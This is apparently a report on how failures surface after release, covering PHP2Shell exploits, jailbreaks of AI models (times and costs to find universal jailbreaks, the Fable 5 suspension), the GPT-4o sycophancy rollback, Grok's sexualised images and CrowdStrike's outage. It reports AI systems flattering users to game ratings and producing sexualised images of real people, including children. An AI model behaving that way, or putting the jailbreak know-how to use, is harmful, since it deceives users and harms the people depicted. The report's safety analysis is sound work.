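The leak can't explain the attempt Amazon recorded on 17 October, because the attempt came three days before the leak. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, suggests that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Whittaker still thinks coordinated disclosure worked, because large web hosts received patches before the public release and the expected wave of mass hacking did not follow.

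### How far the attacks went

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attempts to exploit PHP2Shell began soon after the patches appeared. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) puts the number of attempts in the millions by 22 October. Wiz saw only a limited number in its own data. Such counts are a poor guide to damage, because one attacker can send requests to a huge number of servers without breaking into any.

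The date of the first attack also depends on whether failed attempts count. PHP2Shell's time to exploit was minus four days when measured to the first known attempt, and plus three days when measured to the first published evidence of success.

The largest known campaign, which the security firm Dream discovered on 25 October, gained control of 25 servers. Dream thought the attackers were probably Chinese and using AI. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes 24 compromised firewalls in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported on 27 October that the full extent was still unclear but that mass exploitation had apparently not happened.

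One reason may be that the flaws were hard to exploit. Wiz had warned that AI removed the difficulty of adapting an attack to each version of PHP, yet it later reported finding no public attack code that worked against any target. Tsai quotes an explanation that the attack worked much better on an isolated machine than on a busy server, where other visitors' requests interfered with it.

Precautions probably also limited the number of victims. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and governments across Europe took servers offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the flaws were a real emergency or whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known victims can't settle this, because successful precautions would also have kept the number small.

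The number may also rise. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, spies had typically been inside a network for 122 days before anyone noticed them. A spy who broke in on 21 October 2026 and stayed hidden that long would be discovered in late February 2027.

### Installing the fix

The web host DreamHost applied the PHP updates across its entire network, which protected all its customers without any effort on their part. People running their own servers spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package, and how to tell whether it had installed, as described in InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

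Twelve hours after the fix was released, the security company Qualys found that its customers had patched only 199,000 of about 156 million PHP installations, or 0.13%, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026). Twelve hours is little time to install a fix, and the number of installations is not the number of websites, since one machine may have several installations.

Many of the others could not install the patch. More than 70% of the installations may never get one, according to Qualys data in *Qualys offers free help after PHP2Shell flaw disclosure* (Sugue, 2026). A major reason is that they run PHP versions that the developers no longer support. Their owners first have to move to a newer version, which may break their websites.

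That leaves at most 47 million installations that could take the patch directly. At the pace of the first 12 hours, updating them all would take almost four months. The real pace will have varied as software suppliers prepared their own packages and warnings spread. CISA gave US federal agencies three days, but that order did not apply to most website owners.

Even those who updated on the first day would need to update again, because a related flaw became public two days after the release, before PHP had a fix for it. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* that this flaw would not get an emergency patch. Almost four weeks later, PHP announced updates that would fix it, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

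On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported fixes for seven critical flaws in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, one of which existed because the October repair was incomplete. Four days later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route of attack. A server whose owner had installed the October patch within minutes could therefore still be vulnerable a month later.

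## Jailbreaks found after a model is launched

People find jailbreaks, like most vulnerabilities, by searching for them, but the search for jailbreaks starts much sooner. Thousands of people may try to get past a popular AI model's safeguards on the day it launches, and the first claims of success often appear within days.

### Why the search is fast

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a chatbot, without the specialist skill needed to find a flaw in PHP's source code. If enough people try, someone is likely to succeed early, even if each person has little chance. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic invited the public to attack the model's safeguards in a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks, each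 for a specific task.

If people search independently and each has a constant chance of success per hour, then

average wait for the first jailbreak = *T*/*m*

where *T* is the average time one person needs and *m* is the number of people searching. At the bounty's rate, 1,000 people who all started at launch would have their first success after about half an hour. If the developer made the model ten times as hard to break, they would still need only about five hours. Real searchers copy each other's ideas, and many give up, so these times are only a rough guide. They do show how strongly the wait depends on the size of the crowd.

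Searchers can also start with techniques that worked on earlier models. The research non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, which a simple web search could find in about fifteen minutes. Developers can retry old techniques too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran known jailbreaks against its new model before release and found no material loss of resistance.

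The result of each attempt appears on the screen immediately, so someone who finds a jailbreak can post it within minutes, and the developer may learn of it the same day without anyone being harmed first. But only people who want credit will publish. Someone who plans to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and the flaw then stays hidden until the developer notices the misuse or somebody else finds the same technique.

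### How long experts need

A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour. The best-known measurements of how long jailbreaks take to find are for universal ones. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares tests of two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make each system help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system. The second system required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

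These figures are for experienced attackers, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. They measure how long it took to make the system comply with harmful requests, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a beginner could have used them.

Part of the 40-fold rise arises because the first test reused a known vulnerability, while the second required finding a new one. If the first developer had fixed that vulnerability before the test, the search might have taken much longer, even if the safeguards were otherwise no better. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

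An improvement in one model's resistance to jailbreaks does not carry over to others. The UK AI Security Institute found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and scores on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering. By the time of the talk, Davies's team had broken every system it had tested.

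Jailbreaks in cybersecurity have also been found within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) appeared on 23 April. In tests of the model, the institute developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

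The institute tested the next model in several rounds before its general release in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as developing an attack, and they appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

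The testers had information that real attackers lack. They could read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and learn immediately how the safeguards had classified each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer. But the institute has a limited number of testers, while the public can keep searching for as long as the model is available.

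OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one A100, a common AI chip. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and further changes reduced this to zero. This result doesn't show how the safeguards would handle other attacks.

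FAR.AI measured the cost of finding a universal attack instead of the time. Its researchers built a toolkit that recombines known techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. They then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

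| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cybersecurity, $58 for an attack that worked in every subject tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below about $14,000 |

The institute's experts had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours, while FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. The results are compatible because the experts had inside information and OpenAI had since worked to block what they found. FAR.AI's estimates are also for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold.

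Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, are more encouraging. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's standard of unlocking blocked behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added measures against them. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate a new model's resistance to jailbreaks. For example, the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card use prompts designed to break older models.

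### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In a headline, the newsletter Understanding AI called Fable 5 "the most locked-down public model we've ever seen".

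The bounty was part of the testing before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations tested the model for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

Within about two days of Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company said that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that others contained information already in public sources.

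Amazon's researchers separately got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export control order on 12 June barring foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

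*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, the same day OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

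The relaunched model had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others.

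The new classifier also blocks more legitimate requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. An early prototype described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* had the same problem, refusing too many harmless queries, and it also needed a lot of computing power. A test of OpenAI's biological safeguards by the organisation SecureBio gives some idea of how large the increase could be. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%.

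Two days after Fable 5 returned, a security researcher claimed to have jailbroken it again. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) presents this as an online rumour, and it remains weak evidence about the new safeguards.

### Was it a serious failure?

Anthropic argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. In its statement on the day of the order, the company said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. It had warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. It argued that withdrawing a model over each narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

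Critics judge Fable 5 by what its safeguards were meant to do. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) describes it as the supposedly safe version of a dangerous model, with protections intended to prevent its use for cyberattacks. He notes that people bypassed them within days. On this view, a way around the safeguards is itself a failure, even though the first outputs were harmless, because the safeguards are the reason the public may use such a capable model.

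Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only a few examples. The comparison shows what other models could do with the flaws in Amazon's report, though it can't fully establish what the bypass would have produced on harder targets, where Fable 5 might have outperformed those models.

One of those examples also does not fit well with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. In a later post on its safeguards, Anthropic lists developing exploits among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block. Older models could write the demonstration code, so it may have been harmless, but it seems close to a category Anthropic considers dangerous.

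The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic. The order could be defended on the grounds that little was known on 12 June, when the model had been public for three days. The model's underlying abilities were also exceptional, and a suspension could be reversed, unlike a major cyberattack. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, saying the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. It also cites a reported letter in which Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and cooperate on future releases.

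That approval could mean either that officials came to see the original bypass as minor or that they were satisfied only because of the new classifier. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the order was probably a harsh response to this particular finding, although officials could not have been sure of that at the time.

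Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-5.6* that severe harm takes many steps, and finding a weakness in code is only one of them. Safeguards that stop attackers from linking the steps can therefore remove much of the danger while still letting defenders find flaws in their own code. This works only if the safeguards can distinguish offensive from defensive use.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

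Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Software vulnerabilities already have a standard severity score. After the relaunch, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, an equivalent for jailbreaks that it developed with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its total score across four measures.

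| Measure | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Gives expert-level help that could have severe consequences | Gives nothing that existing tools don't |
| Breadth | Works for many targets or kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works on the first or second try | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | Already public, or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

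If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. In other cases, reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if, for instance, a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to block it.

Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that let a model find that flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

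According to Anthropic, other models could do everything that the bypass in Amazon's report unlocked, so it too would presumably be rated CJS-0. The scale therefore builds in Anthropic's central argument from the dispute. The rule is a reasonable measure of added harm, since an attacker gains little by jailbreaking one model to get what another provides without a jailbreak. But it means that a jailbreak of a well-protected model gets a lower severity rating whenever a weakly protected competitor gains the same capabilities, even though the total danger may have risen.

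Anthropic is working on a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and OpenAI said in September that it was also helping to define one with industry partners. Until they agree, organizations use different tests even to decide whether a jailbreak is "universal". FAR.AI requires success on three-quarters of requests in a subject, while OpenAI first looks for success on several examples and then checks whether the model can still complete longer tasks.

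### Claims, findings and misuse

The table separates public claims from what developers or professional testers confirmed. "None disclosed" means only that no real attack using the jailbreak appears in the accounts above.

| Model and launch | Public claim | Confirmed finding | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | The UK institute tested both, and Davies reports that it broke every system it tested | None disclosed |
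| GPT-5.5 (23 April 2026) | – | Universal cyber jailbreak after six hours' work by the UK institute | None disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026) | Within about two days, disputed by Anthropic | Amazon's bypass, known to the government by 12 June and narrow according to Anthropic | None disclosed |
| Claude Fable 5 (relaunch, 1 July 2026) | Within about two days, unconfirmed | – | None disclosed |
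| GPT-5.6 (general release, 9 July 2026) | – | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the UK institute's tests before launch, often within hours | None disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | – | OpenAI's own searches found jailbreaks that gave help with developing attacks | None disclosed |

Most of the confirmed findings came from testing before or around the launch, and the claims that spread fastest afterwards were the least well supported. The lack of recorded misuse is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who succeeds has no reason to announce it. Investigators who find malicious code also may not be able to tell which model helped write it, or whether it took a jailbreak. FAR.AI notes that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and to develop exploits.

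### Why the first jailbreak is a poor measure of harm

The time to the first jailbreak depends heavily on publicity. The average wait is *T*/*m*, where *T* is the average time one searcher would need and *m* is the number of searchers. If a famous model has ten times the *T* of an obscure one but a hundred times as many searchers, it will be jailbroken in a tenth of the time on average. News reports of the first jailbreak would then make the better-protected model look worse.

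The time to a first jailbreak also doesn't account for what happens after the jailbreak is found. Suppose a narrow jailbreak is published an hour after a model launches, a thousand people try it, and the developer blocks it the next day. None of them gets anything they couldn't have found elsewhere. A second model has no public jailbreak for six months, but one criminal group finds a universal jailbreak in the second week and secretly uses it for the rest of that time. Nearly all the harm comes from the second model, even though it took far longer to jailbreak.

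For cyberattacks, a jailbreak's reliability matters more than whether it works once, because an attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. OpenAI says this is why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. If an attack takes 50 exchanges and a jailbreak works 95% of the time on each, the chance of getting through all 50 without a block is about 8%. At 99%, the chance is about 61%. An attacker can retry after a block, but every retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice the account.

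The date of the first jailbreak matters even less for a model with published weights, because anyone can switch off the outer safeguards on their own copy. The UK AI Security Institute found that even the refusals trained into such models took few resources to remove.

The effort needed for a universal jailbreak is a better measure than the date of the first claim, because it shows roughly who can afford to attack. A safeguard that costs $24 to defeat stops almost no determined attacker, while one that costs $14,000 will deter most people acting alone. A state or a large criminal group can easily pay that much. The institute argues that strong safeguards are still useful even if they only delay misuse, because defenders can use the extra time to prepare for when dangerous abilities become cheap.

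## Failures noticed within days and what staged release can catch

Some failures, unlike most jailbreaks and vulnerabilities, appear in ordinary use, and a large audience can expose them within a weekend. Acting on them and getting a fix to the people affected can take much longer.

### The GPT-4o update, day by day

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI changed the model's personality several times a year and expected that month's update to be fairly subtle. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

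| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as intended |
| Late that night | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

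The updated model was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas.

Discovery took about three days from the start of the rollout, and the full response took about two more. The change on Sunday night was quick because a new system prompt, the written instructions that the developer supplies to the model in every conversation, takes effect without retraining. The rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched models.

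OpenAI has not said how many people used the faulty version. The rollout was complete by Friday, so the number could be a large share of the 500 million. The fault was probably easy to notice because it affected so many conversations and people remembered how the model had behaved a few days earlier. If the same change had happened gradually over a year, it might have drawn far fewer complaints.

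### Why the tests passed

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and adjusting the model to produce more of what scores well. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

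The offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good. None of the offline tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. It measured ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and how much they used the product. A chatbot that flatters people can do better on all of these. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge them, so that replies look better without being better.

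A larger test would not have helped. Suppose flattery raises the share of positive ratings from 80% to 82%. With 10,000 ratings for each version, the difference is already too large to attribute to chance. A million ratings would only make the company more confident in releasing the faulty model. The A/B test also used the same kind of rating as the training, so it was unlikely to reveal that those ratings were misleading.

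OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and users who liked the model, and it chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

That was harder to see at the time. Experienced testers may feel vaguely uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens. Still, the testers were the only part of the process that picked up the problem. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the numbers look good.

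### Images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can address Grok in public posts, and it replies publicly. People had used it to undress women in photographs as early as May 2025. In late December, X added a button for editing images, and many complaints soon followed, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026).

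On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days through 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Estimates of how many were sexualised depend on the definition.

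| Estimate | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a research group, published 5 January | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group | 20,000 | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million |

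The first row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the other two from Conger and colleagues. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and projected a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error puts the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for any mistakes in judging age or content.

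Discovery was fast because the images were public. On 2 January Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to put people into bikinis, and French ministers reported the content to prosecutors. Fatimah also quotes a post from Grok's account saying that safeguards had lapsed and urgent fixes were under way, but a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what the company's staff knew or were doing.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, by limiting it to paying users. On the lower estimate, Grok posted about 1.2 million sexualised images of women in the six days after 2 January, if the images appeared at a steady rate. In mid-January X said it would stop Grok's public account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible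 on X on 15 January.

The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts with photographs of themselves. Grok fulfilled 45 of their first 55 requests, according to a summary by dev.ua. In 17 cases it did so after the reporters had said they would use the image to humiliate the person in it.

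Restricting only the public account also made the remaining misuse harder to measure. Researchers could count public posts, but they can't see what people generate privately, and the people in the photographs may never learn that their pictures were used. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised deepfakes were still on the service.

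Regulators have moved more slowly than the company. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) showed the case still open in mid-October, with no provisional findings. The European Commission's investigation also had no outcome by early December, when Vergnolle (2026) pointed out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have learned about the problem from the news as quickly as anyone else, but would have struggled to fix it.

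### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which many large organisations run on their computers. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, the company released a small file meant to help Falcon detect a new kind of attack. Windows computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

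Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty update had affected 8.5 million devices by then. That is about 109,000 a minute. The affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services.

The underlying flaw was almost five months old. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it went undetected. In February, the company had given Falcon a new type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. All the early rules had a wildcard in the 21st field, which means "accept anything", so Falcon never read the missing value. One of the new rules in July had a specific condition there. To check it, Falcon read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

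Withdrawing the file protected every computer that had not yet received it, but did little for those already crashing. They had to stay running and connected long enough to download a replacement, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Some recovered after several restarts. For others, someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July.

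By 24 July, the number of Falcon's Windows installations online was more than 97% of its level the week before, and by 29 July it was about 99%. These percentages include installations that never crashed, so they overstate how much of the damage people had repaired. If half of the installations had crashed, 97% online would mean that 6% of the crashed ones were still down.

| | GPT-4o | Grok images | CrowdStrike |
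|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 24 April 2025 | Late December 2025 | 19 July 2024, 04:09 UTC |
| Discovery | By 27 April | Public reports by 2 January 2026 | Within 78 minutes |
| First response | Night of 27 April | 8 January | 05:27 UTC |
| Later progress | Rollback complete around 29 April | Images still on the service in June | About 99% of installations online by 29 July |
| Number affected | Up to about 500 million weekly users | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images | 8.5 million devices |

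OpenAI could fix its failure centrally. CrowdStrike reacted far sooner, but its customers needed days to recover because the damage was on their machines. X controlled Grok centrally and had early warning, so its slow and partial response is harder to excuse on technical grounds.

### How staged release works

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group first and widens access only if no problem appears. CrowdStrike already released Falcon's main program this way, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. It did not stage the detection files, which it wanted to send out quickly to counter new attacks. After the crash, it began staging these too.

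The developer first gives the new version to a fraction of users, a group engineers often call the canary. Choosing this group at random makes it resemble the remaining users, who stay on the old version and serve as a comparison. If complaints rise in both groups, the cause is probably something external, such as a holiday or a news story, but if they rise only in the canary, the cause is probably the new version. This comparison makes a flaw much easier to spot when the ordinary rate of complaints keeps changing.

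The developer then has to wait long enough for failures to occur and for reports to arrive. A one-day stage on a Tuesday gives no evidence about weekend use. But waiting delays improvements and may leave people exposed to attacks that the new version would stop.

The developer must also decide which signals to watch. Some, such as crashes or the number of machines that suddenly go offline, need no effort from users. Others depend on people giving ratings or making complaints.

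The last choice is a stopping rule, which specifies in advance which results will halt the release or trigger a rollback. Without one, staff under pressure to launch can explain away each bad sign as it appears. But an overly sensitive rule produces false alarms. If a company watches 20 independent signals and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. Cutting the chance for each signal to 0.1% lowers the overall chance to 2%, but real problems then have to be larger to be detected.

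If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to a random 1% of the affected machines and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staff might have taken longer to notice fewer crashes, but tens of thousands of machines going offline at once would have been hard to miss.

### What a 1% stage can detect

Take a service with a billion uses a day that gives a new version to a random 1% of its users for one day. The new version then gets about 10 million uses. If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each use, the chance of at least one failure during the stage is

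1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10,000,000*p*)

A failure can be discovered this way only if someone reports it, so the last column of the table gives the chance of receiving at least one report, assuming that one in 1,000 failures is reported.

| Frequency of the failure | Expected failures in the stage | Chance of at least one failure | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |
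| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |

A failure that occurs once in a million uses will almost certainly happen during the stage, but there is only a 1% chance that the developer will hear of it. If staff wait for 50 reports before acting, as in the earlier model, the failure has to affect about one use in 200 for them to expect that many reports in a day. If the software automatically reports every failure, as it can for well-instrumented crashes, the threshold falls to one use in 200,000.

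The benefit of staging therefore depends on the failure. Suppose a flaw does harm in one use out of 100 and takes three days to repair once discovered. With a full release, 50 reports arrive in about seven minutes, but some 30 million harmful uses happen before the repair. If the release is first limited to a 1% stage, the 50 reports take half a day to arrive, but only about 350,000 harmful uses happen before the repair, nearly 99% fewer.

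A one-day stage won't catch a flaw that does harm on one use in 100,000. At 1% of a billion uses a day, 50 reports would take 500 days to arrive, and no company will hold back a release that long. The full release goes ahead with the flaw undetected, and the flaw still does harm on about 80,000 uses, as in the earlier example without a stage.

Longer stages and larger fractions improve these odds, but only in proportion to the added exposure. A week at 10% gives 70 times as many uses as a day at 1%, but it also puts ten times as many people at risk at any moment.

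### Failures that pass through every stage

Staged release misses some failures no matter how many uses the stage includes. A failure that takes six months to recognize will go unnoticed in any practical stage, which is the main reason staged release offers little protection against lasting psychological harm.

A staged release also can't stop a failure that the chosen signals miss. OpenAI tried the sycophantic model on a small group first, and the metrics were favourable. The company noticed the problem only when it released the update to everyone and paid attention to what people were saying. It might have found the problem in the small group by asking a sample of them about their conversations, or by having reviewers read some with their permission.

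Later users may also differ from the first group. Employees and volunteers tend to know the product well and forgive its faults. A random sample is better but may still include few people from a small group. For a language that accounts for one use in 1,000, as in the earlier example, a 1% stage includes about 10,000 uses a day in that language. A flaw that harms 1% of them causes 100 harmful uses a day but, on average, only one report every ten days.

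The same can happen with unusual inputs. Between 5 March and 24 April, CrowdStrike sent out four rules of the new type, and all of them worked. By July, the flawed code had in effect been through a long trial on customers' machines, but none of the four rules used the 21st field, so the trial never tested the part that failed.

Misuse can also depend on the size of the audience. Grok produced about 14 times as many images in the nine days after Musk's post as in the nine days before, as people saw what others had made and copied them. A 1% trial might have shown a modest number of abusive requests, and the developer could have estimated the risk by multiplying that number by 100. The real figure could be many times higher, because this kind of copying needs a large audience. Testing whether the tool would undress people at all would have been more useful than measuring how often early users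 asked it to.

### GPT-5.6's limited preview

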